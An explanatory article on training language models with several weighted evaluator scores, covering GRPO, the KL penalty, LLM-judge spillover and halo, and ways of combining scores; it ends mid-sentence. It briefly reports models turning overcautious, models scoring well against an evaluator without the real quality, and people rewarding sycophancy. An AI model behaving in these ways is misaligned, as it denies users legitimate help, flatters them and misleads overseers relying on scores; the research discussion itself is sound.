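# Training a language model on several weighted evaluator judgments, and how far the weights control the result

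## How a model is trained on several judgments at once

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and drawing from them. It is first trained on an enormous body of existing text, which makes it good at continuing a text but not necessarily at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an evaluator grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely.

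The grade can cover several qualities at once. A developer who wants helpful, correct and short answers can ask a grader three separate questions about each answer, turn the three verdicts into numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Each quality is then a training objective, and the weights appear to control the balance between objectives. Whether raising the weight on correctness makes the model more correct depends on every step between the grader's question and the finished model.

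The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a good reply. Preference fine-tuning moves it toward answers that people like, which is largely a matter of style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Weighted judgments can be used in either of the last two methods or combine them, as when a program checks correctness and another model judges clarity.

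### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and samples one or more answers. Because the sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Training depends on these differences, because an algorithm can only reinforce the kinds of answers that the policy samples.

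An evaluator then judges each answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which the evaluator was a reward model: a language model altered to return a single number instead of text. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. The method worked well enough to set a pattern for the field. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An evaluator can also be a short program or an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the answer along with a question such as "Is this answer correct?" The number that any evaluator's verdict yields for one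 objective is called a score.

The training algorithm needs one number per answer, however many scores there are. That number is the reward, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum, which Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, write as

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r₁ is the score on the first objective, w₁ the weight on it, and so on. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, set out the whole sequence for a model that solves mathematics problems. Take a batch of problems. Sample a group of answers to each. Score every answer on accuracy, conciseness and clarity, here by simple rules that return 0 or 1. Multiply by the weights, add, and update the model on the sums. (Their own method inserts one more multiplier before the update, which rewards progress on all the objectives together.)

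The update makes answers with a high reward more likely and answers with a low reward less likely, so it needs a standard for what counts as high. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets this standard from the critic, a second network that learns to estimate how much reward to expect and is often as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, has no critic and instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. In that paper, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards were. The result is called the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the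 further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

The standard each answer is compared against changes during training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the group's mean reward as a dynamic baseline, so an answer that beat its group's average early in training may fall below the average later, when the policy has improved. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a large released model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving its benchmark results.

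The update depends only on the weighted sum of the scores. An answer that reaches 0.7 by being very helpful and one that reaches 0.7 by being very correct produce the same training signal, so the developer has to choose weights beforehand that reflect how much each quality should count.

The last part of the loop is a brake. Evaluators make mistakes, and a policy that moves far enough from its origins can end up producing text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for drifting from the starting model. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training pushes up

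R(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose the policy has made some answer ten times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.23. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, that is a lot.

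In practice, β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. The two values are not directly comparable because the rewards were on different scales. On any scale, β holds back movement toward every objective at once. If it is large enough, the model stays near its starting balance between the objectives, however the developer sets the weights.

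### What one overall score hides

The training loop doesn't require separate scores. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors for one overall ranking, which is simpler. But an overall ranking already contains a balance between qualities, and nobody can recover that balance from the ranking afterwards.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in some user requests, such as requests for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was "what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a different balance from the one used to judge the finished model. They disclose this in the paper, but the mismatch can't be detected from the reward, which was a single number. The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.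 Some of the disagreement must be carelessness and some is probably people weighing the same qualities differently, but a single ranking cannot separate the two.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as committing to a "developer-chosen average preference". Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) object in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* that an average "picks winners among objectives" that different people would weight differently.

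Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, partly separated the qualities by collecting one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. The two judgments often conflicted, and a reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers then trained a reward model on both sets, which again produced a single score. Earlier in the project, this approach had led to policies that answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to a user who had expressed slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness, where refusing is easy to learn and scores very well, and too little on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by including a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the training. That share was in effect a weight, but an imprecise one, because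 it also changed which prompts the model trained on.

Separate questions with explicit weights are meant to make such choices visible. Suppose an LLM judge reads two answers to the same prompt and scores each from 0 to 1 on two questions, one about helpfulness and one about correctness.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
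| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, answer 2 has the higher weighted average, 0.70 to 0.65. Changing only the weights, to 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness, puts answer 1 ahead, 0.80 to 0.64. If these two answers made up a whole GRPO group, the first setting would make answer 2 more likely and the second would make answer 1 more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the two settings should produce different models.

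The example also shows that changing a weight can have an abrupt effect. The preference switches when the weight on helpfulness passes 4/7 (about 0.57), so moving the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 changes only the size of the gap, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses the result. Real training averages over many prompts, each with its own switching point. This makes the overall effect smoother, though how much depends on how the scores are spread.

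Neither answer in the table is better on both counts. A third answer with 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness would be worse than answer 2 on both, and no sensible balance would favour it. The same reasoning applies to whole models when they are compared by their average quality over many prompts. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A model off the front can still improve on one objective without getting worse on the others. Among models on the front, the weights are supposed to determine which trade-off the developer gets.

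### Three tests of control

A weight is useful as a control only if the developer can predict what changing it will do. Three things can go wrong, and each needs its own test.

The first test is whether the measured quality rises when a developer raises the weight on its objective. He and colleagues look for a monotonic relationship between the chosen weights and the outcome, meaning that more weight on a quality never yields less of it.

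The second test is whether changing the weight changes the quality by a predictable amount. A small change in the weight should have a small effect, so that the developer can estimate roughly how much to change it. If raising a weight from 0.1 to 0.5 has no effect and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 has the full effect, the weight passes the test of direction but is still a poor control.

The third test is for side effects. Qualities that the developer did not mean to change should stay the same. When the weights add up to one, raising one lowers another, so some loss on the second objective is expected as the model moves along the Pareto front. The loss counts as a side effect only if it is larger than the trade-off requires. A change in a quality that no weight covers is also a side effect.

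The last two tests draw on *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to measure both together. The researchers asked language models to rewrite texts, for example to make them harder to read and slightly longer, and placed each text as a point in a space with four axes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. One arrow runs from the original text to the requested one, and another runs from the original to the model's rewrite. The error is the gap between the ends of the two arrows. The part along the direction of the request is miscalibration, meaning the model did too much or too little of what the user asked for. The part at right angles to it is the side effect, which a single overall grade would not separate from miscalibration.

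Side effects were the larger problem. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the best model on this measure, had a median ratio of sideways movement to total movement of 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects stayed high. These models were following instructions in a prompt, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of reward weights. Chang and colleagues also trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning to reduce its distance from the requested point, in a simpler space with two axes. The training helped a great deal, but side effects remained even though the penalty explicitly covered both axes.

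Four axes also cover only part of a model's behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents a set of tests for methods that push a model toward a chosen concept. The tests check for damage in three other areas: language quality, general abilities such as knowledge and mathematics, and safety and reliability. A developer who adjusts the weight on brevity would have reason to check all three.

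All three tests are meant to measure the quality itself, so they should not rely only on the evaluator used in training. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to get high scores from that evaluator will pass even if its outputs lack the quality.

### Weights fixed in advance and balances chosen in use

In the basic method, the developer fixes the weights before training begins. Lu and colleagues compared three sets of weights for their mathematics model, including one that put 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 each on conciseness and clarity. Because the weights shape the reward used in training, each new combination requires another training run, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Trying every combination in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three.

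The alternative is to choose the balance after training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model on many balances, each written into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", so that a user can later ask for any balance. They report that this took about a tenth of the computing time needed to train a separate model for each one.

He and colleagues reserve the word "controllability" for this second arrangement and call the first one alignment. The three tests apply to both, but they compare different things. When the balance is chosen in use, the tester changes the prompt and observes a single model. When the weights are fixed, the tester has to compare models from separate training runs, which can differ by chance even with the same weights. Many experiments, including Tsoi and Dönmez's, train only one model per setting, so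 a small difference between neighbouring settings may be due to chance rather than the weights.

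## Asking the evaluator separate questions

If a judge's helpfulness score also rises when an answer is more correct, the weight on helpfulness applies to correctness too, and this cannot be detected from the reward. The weights' control over the result therefore depends first on the wording of the evaluator questions and on how separately the judge answers them.

### Turning a quality into a number

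Developers use four main formats. The table applies each to correctness, using a prompt that asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest.

| Format | Evaluator question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is this answer correct?" | 1 or 0, sometimes ½ for "unsure" |
| Rating scale | "How correct is this answer, from 1 to 5?" | The rating |
| Comparison | "Which answer is more correct, A or B?" | For example 1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss |
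| Criteria written for the prompt | "Does the answer give a figure near 70°C?", "Does it mention air pressure?" | The share of criteria that the answer meets |

A yes-or-no question is the simplest kind, but it gives no credit for partial improvement. If every response in a GRPO group gets a "no", the policy learns nothing about that objective from the group. Some evaluators instead return a probability, such as a 70% chance of "yes", which a developer could use as a finer score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of these "decision models", which write no text.

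Rating scales are also finer, but judges use them very differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, although all twelve judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect). A constant difference in harshness would not affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But on two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher toward the better essays, which shrinks the score differences between answers that GRPO learns from.

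Comparisons avoid the scale problem but often have no winner. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators called a tie in 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of those about truthfulness, but in only 13.8% of those about overall quality. The LLM judges called far fewer ties, so on safety they often picked a winner where people saw no difference. The judges also kept their verdicts in only 65% of comparisons, on average, when the two answers were shown in the opposite order.

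Criteria written for each prompt are easier to check, but writing them takes work. For *RubricEval*, a test of LLM judges, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,685 such criteria for 4,273 instructions, or just under five per instruction.

The wording matters as much as the format. Take two questions that a developer might both label "correctness":

- "Is the answer free of false statements?"
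- "Does the answer give the user the right solution?"

For the Everest prompt, the reply "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" passes the first question and fails the second. A reply that gives the right temperature but the wrong height for the mountain fails the first and passes the second. The same weight on "correctness" would therefore produce different models depending on which question the evaluator is asked. Training on the first would reward short, vague replies, while training on the second would reward committing to an answer, with less care about the details around it.

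Small changes in wording can change the verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and quality. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from harsh to lenient changed little in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but a lot in English (0.56).

### The same rule, alone and in a list

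Putting all the requirements into one prompt lets the judge read the answer only once, but Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that it changes the verdicts. They simplified 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and had six judges check 500 scenarios against them. Each judge checked the rules one per call and also all together in a single call.

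In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules.

A judge counts as inconsistent on a scenario when its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and in 40–80% with all 57.

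Some of that growth is arithmetic. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 2% of the time, independently of the others, would flag at least one of 57 rules in about two thirds of harmless scenarios, and a sensible verdict on the whole list would then count as inconsistent. A second measurement avoids this problem by tracking each rule separately. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the violation rate differed significantly between judging the rule alone and judging it in the list, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when the rule was in the list. The largest shifts were often in rules about style, such as being concise, but a rule about preventing imminent harm shifted too. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they had written in the same response, so the inconsistency came mainly from judging individual rules differently in the list,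 rather than from mistakes in combining the verdicts.

The stricter reading may not always be the right one. On their project page, Liao and colleagues give an example in which a slightly drunk user asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker friend, and the AI says yes. When the judge saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, it found a violation. When it saw the full list of rules, it decided that the AI was encouraging safe behavior. The Model Spec doesn't include correct verdicts to check these against. Lawyers also interpret a rule in light of the rules around it, but they do so explicitly, whereas in a reward the change in interpretation is hidden. If the judge passes both an answer that breaks a rule and one that keeps it, the weight on that rule adds nothing to the difference between their rewards.

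Three judges became more consistent and two became less consistent when they had to first write out a verdict on every rule. Training worked better, as Liao and colleagues used GRPO to bring one judge's verdicts on the list of rules closer to its verdicts on single rules, which cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and both of the best rewritten lists stated which rules take priority over others. The researchers left open whether a more consistent judge would produce a better policy.

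### When one quality affects the score for another

Even when an evaluator is asked about each quality in a separate call, other qualities can still affect its score. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that had to rate only the relevance of a news summary, meaning whether it included the important content. The evaluator also marked the summary down for being disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

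Their measure of this spillover, CorrGap, needs texts that people have already scored on several qualities. It works as follows for relevance:

1. For each text, convert the human scores to percentiles and take the difference between the percentile for relevance and the average percentile for the other qualities.
2. Among texts with the same human score for relevance, put the half with the larger differences in one group and the rest in the other. Doing this score by score gives both groups a similar range of relevance scores.
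3. In each group, calculate how well the judge's relevance scores correlate with the human ones. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations.

A judge that considers only relevance should do equally well in both groups, but one influenced by other qualities will do worse where those qualities conflict with relevance.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models as judges of news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Averaged over the four tasks, the gap in correlation was between 0.12 and 0.22, depending on the model and the scoring method. That is large compared with the judges' overall correlation with the human scores, which averaged only 0.21 to 0.43. Larger models generally agreed better with people but did not reliably have smaller gaps.

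The human scores may contain the same spillover. The researchers found that annotators did not disagree more on the texts whose qualities diverged, but this is only partly reassuring, because annotators who all make the same mistake also agree.

Telling the judge to ignore the other qualities barely changed the average gap, which went from 18.3 to 18.6 points for one model, from 16.1 to 16.3 for another and from 16.4 to 16.1 for a third. Li and Chaturvedi's remedy, DimCheck, edits the judge's written reasoning. For each of the other qualities in turn, it deletes evidence that concerns only that quality. The judge then scores the text again from the edited reasoning. This lowered the gap by about 2 points for each model, with about the same accuracy. On one dataset, DimCheck added 120 minutes of computing to a 20-minute job, but using a smaller model trained to do the editing cut the extra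 time to about 20 minutes.

The improvement is small considering how much DimCheck deleted. It edited between 56% and 84% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model, but only 8–10% of the scores changed. The judge still sees the original text when it scores again, so much of the spillover may come from that text rather than from the reasoning.

FactScore, an existing method for scoring whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, uses narrower questions. It splits the summary into small claims and checks each one against the source. Its gap was 5 to 6 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 12 to 22 points for the ordinary judge on the same quality. However, splitting a quality into yes-or-no questions doesn't reliably reduce the gap. A checklist method in the same study lowered it on news summaries but raised it on conversations.

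### Real correlation and halo

Correlated scores do not prove spillover, because the qualities themselves may go together. Someone who writes good arguments often has good grammar too, and Rao and Callison-Burch report that human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in one widely used dataset. A judge that scored each quality with no spillover would still reproduce any real correlation.

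Scores can also correlate because of halo, the spill of an overall impression into each separate score, which psychologists have studied in human raters for a century. Sunkavalli's audit applies their methods to LLM judges. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's harshness and the difficulty of the criterion. If a judge scores an essay above the prediction for both grammar and argument, the shared surplus can't come from the essay's general quality, which the prediction already includes. The audit measures halo as the average correlation between the differences between actual and predicted scores. The raw scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and most of this was real correlation between the skills. These differences correlated at 0.26 on average.

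Whether that is worse than what people do depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli registered the main analysis in advance, and it set judges on Portuguese essays against human raters on English ones. The judges appeared to show more halo, 0.26 against 0.15. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters and put everyone into one statistical model, which reversed the result:

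| | Halo of the LLM judges | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli added this matched comparison after seeing the first result and treats the question as unresolved, partly because the human raters' halo rose from 0–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 once the model included the judges. The matched comparison is still the fairer of the two, and it weakens the case for treating human scores as a clean standard, which is how CorrGap treats them.

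A developer without human scores can test for spillover more directly by taking a clear, correct answer, changing one number so that it is wrong, and asking the clarity question again. If the clarity score falls, that is spillover, because the answer is still as clear as it was. Li and Chaturvedi point out that such edits are hard to construct for some qualities. For example, it is difficult to make a summary less relevant without changing anything else about it.

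### One call per question or one for all

Asking each question in its own call should reduce halo. In Sunkavalli's test of six inexpensive judges, it cut median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Li and Chaturvedi's results are mixed. Putting all the qualities into one call raised the average gap from 16.4 to 20.5 points for one model, barely changed it for a second and lowered it slightly for a third.

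The evidence on accuracy conflicts more clearly. Pan and colleagues compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole list, using yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. When the judges explained their reasoning first, GPT-4.1 reached 82% accuracy with separate calls and 70% with a single call, and a smaller model reached 77% and 70%. These figures give equal importance to criteria that the answer met and criteria that it missed. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on five broad qualities and found that separate calls lowered agreement with people, by 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also gave reasons.

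The way Pan and colleagues built their test probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. They kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed after reading the whole list, so the test consists of cases that had already caused trouble for that method. They then took the reference answers largely from judges that looked at one criterion at a time. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of these answers, so the advantage is unlikely to be entirely an artifact. The kind of question may explain the rest of the conflict, since a judge can easily overlook a narrow requirement in a list, such as a word limit, but is less likely to forget about truthfulness.

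Separate calls raise the cost by less than the increase in the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, judging one criterion at a time cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as judging the whole list, and their conclusions about accuracy were the same either way. For a few separately weighted objectives, separate calls look worth the money because they make the scores less entangled. The case that they also improve accuracy is weak.

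### Why more judges add little

Averaging several judges would remove these errors if each judge made different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

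where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, once by 6.5 points.

Judges also share errors when they score separate qualities. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, when one of the five best judges was wrong about a comparison, another was wrong about it 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident mistakes, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. They suspect that some of these only count as mistakes because the human raters followed conventions that the written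 questions didn't mention. If so, improving the questions would help more than adding another judge.

Using a different judge for each objective would prevent one impression formed in a single call from influencing every score. But if the judges share biases, some of this spillover would remain, and averaging scores across a panel of judges would not remove it either.

### What spillover does to a weight

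A simple model shows the effect. Let q₁ be an answer's true helpfulness and q₂ its true correctness, and suppose that a fraction a of each quality leaks into the score for the other:

r₁ = q₁ + a·q₂ and r₂ = q₂ + a·q₁

The reward is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = (w₁ + a·w₂)·q₁ + (w₂ + a·w₁)·q₂

The brackets contain the effective weights, which are the ones training applies. Suppose the developer sets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness, and a is 0.3. (This value of a is only illustrative, since neither CorrGap nor the halo measure gives the fraction directly.) The effective weights are then 0.86 and 0.44, a ratio of about two to one instead of the four to one the developer set.

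Raising a weight still shifts the balance in the intended direction, but only about half as far as the developer expects. Even putting all the weight on helpfulness gives it only 77% of the total, so the developer can't reach a true balance of 80 to 20 without giving correctness a negative weight. If a were 1, the two scores would be identical and changing the weights would not affect the balance.

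Li and Chaturvedi found that the spillover varies with the quality of the text. It was worse for good texts in news summaries and stories, and worse for poor texts in conversations. If a developer measures the spillover only once, at the start of training, the correction may therefore no longer fit once the policy has improved.

Spillover is harder to deal with when it comes from a quality that has no separate question, such as length. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, judges preferred the longer answer 65% of the time, and people preferred it 60% of the time. If extra length raises both scores by the same amount and the weights add up to one, the reward rises by that amount whatever the weights are. For example, changing the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8 doesn't change the reward for length.

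## Combining the scores into one reward

The weighted sum is only one way to turn an answer's scores into a reward, and some of the others have no weights to adjust.

### Five functions, four rankings

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tested seven combining functions. Five of them cover the main ideas:

| Function | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ | High scores make up for low ones |
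| Minimum | The lowest of r₁, …, rₙ | Only the weakest score counts |
| Soft minimum | p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T) | Low scores count most |
| Product | (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n) | A score near zero ruins the result |
| Median | The middle score | Extreme scores are ignored |

The soft minimum is a weighted sum in which the scores set the shares pᵢ. The temperature T controls how strongly low scores dominate. The soft minimum approaches the lowest score as T nears zero and the plain average as T becomes very large.

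Take three answers with scores for helpfulness, correctness and brevity. The weights in the sum are equal, and T is 0.5.

| | Help. | Corr. | Brev. | Sum | Minimum | Soft minimum | Product | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.67** | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.55 | **0.90** |
| Answer 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | **0.57** | **0.61** | 0.70 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

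The sum and the median rank the long but excellent answer 1 first. The minimum ranks it last and puts the mediocre answer 3 first. The soft minimum and the product both rank answer 2 first but put different answers second.

A weighted sum could also put answer 3 first, but only if brevity had more than 71% of the weight and the other two objectives split the rest. That weight would then apply to every answer, including answers whose weak point is correctness. The minimum instead depends on whichever score is lowest in each answer. The price is that the developer loses the controls, because the minimum and the median have no weights in these forms. (A product can have them, as exponents on the scores.)

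The soft minimum can even lower the reward when a score improves. Suppose an answer scores 0 on one objective and 0.5 on another, and T is 0.2. Raising the 0.5 to 1 lowers the reward from 0.038 to 0.007, because the improved score loses almost all of its share of the average.

With yes-or-no scores, the minimum and the product both equal 1 if the answer passes every question and 0 otherwise. The policy then learns nothing from a GRPO group in which no answer passes every question, whereas a sum would still separate an answer that passes two questions from one that passes one.

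The sum has the opposite weakness, since an answer can miss a critical requirement and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a sum treats the questions as an unordered checklist, even when some depend on others. Developers can keep the sum and reduce both problems by grouping criteria that must all hold, or by using conditioned rewards, which count a score only when a more important objective has been met.

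*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates one underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts. A verdict counts for more if it separates the current answers well. On hard medical and scientific criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But it assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, so it suits a checklist for one objective better than a trade-off between several.

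### Weights from importance labels

A developer with three objectives can set the weights by hand, as Lu and colleagues did for their mathematics model. This is impractical when every prompt has its own list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one by importance. They gave "Essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "Important" 0.7, "Optional" 0.3 and "Pitfall" (a mistake to avoid) 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

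A weighted sum can favor an answer that fails an essential criterion. In one example, the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. There are two essential criteria (the right formula and a safe dose of about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets all the other criteria scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but misses two important criteria, such as showing the calculation steps and the patient's data, scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. Training would therefore favor the answer with the wrong dose.

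The importance labels made little difference to the trained model's score. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 37.2% when trained on all the criteria with their labels and 38.8% without the labels, a difference that may be due to chance. Training on only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights.

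*From Relevance to Utility* (2026), on the criteria used to train Yuanbao Search, reports a similar pattern. The evaluator agreed with people on 79.3% of 2,000 comparisons with the designed weights and 79.0% with equal weights, a difference of about six comparisons. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge all the criteria with their labels and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall. They say fixed weighted sums offer more control but are sometimes "brittle". With a single rating, however, the judge weights the criteria itself, and a developer can influence the weighting only through the wording of the labels.

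### Weights learned from human choices

Another approach is to infer the weights from people's choices between answers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, models the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = σ( w₁·(r₁ᴬ − r₁ᴮ) + … + wₙ·(rₙᴬ − rₙᴮ) )

where r₁ᴬ is answer A's score on the first objective and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The regression finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices.

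Williams did this for about a dozen principles, and only sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, got a negative weight. Higher scores meant less sycophancy, so the negative weight means that people tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A negative weight can also be a statistical side effect when a score overlaps heavily with others, but that is less likely here because the sycophancy judgments correlated only weakly with the rest.

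A regression weight therefore describes what people chose, which may differ from what the developer wants or what the same people would endorse on reflection. Training with the learned weight would reward sycophancy. Because the scores are separate, the developer can set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new judgments. Williams found that doing so slightly lowered agreement with the human choices, as expected if those choices favored sycophancy.

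### A network that picks the weights for each prompt

Fixed weights work poorly when prompts differ, because safety should count for a lot when a user asks about explosives and very little when the user wants help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network takes the prompt and produces a weight for each score. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The network learns to set them from pairs of answers in which the preferred one is known.

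Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so no set of non-negative weights could have removed the bias toward long answers. The researchers corrected each score before weighting it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This is a practical remedy for spillover that changing the weights can't fix, but the correlation may not stay at zero on a trained policy's answers.

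ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6, and a model more than 40 times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3. ArmoRM differs from the single-score model in both the scores it produces and how it weights them, so the result doesn't show how much the per-prompt weights contributed.

They also prevent the developer from setting the balance directly. The developer has no single safety weight to raise, because a network sets the balance, and its output depends on the prompt and on the preference data it learned from.

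### Less weight on unreliable scores

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) weighted each score by how reliable it seemed to be. They had Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters rate answers on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender. They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all possible ratings are equally common. Ratings with higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets.

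ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

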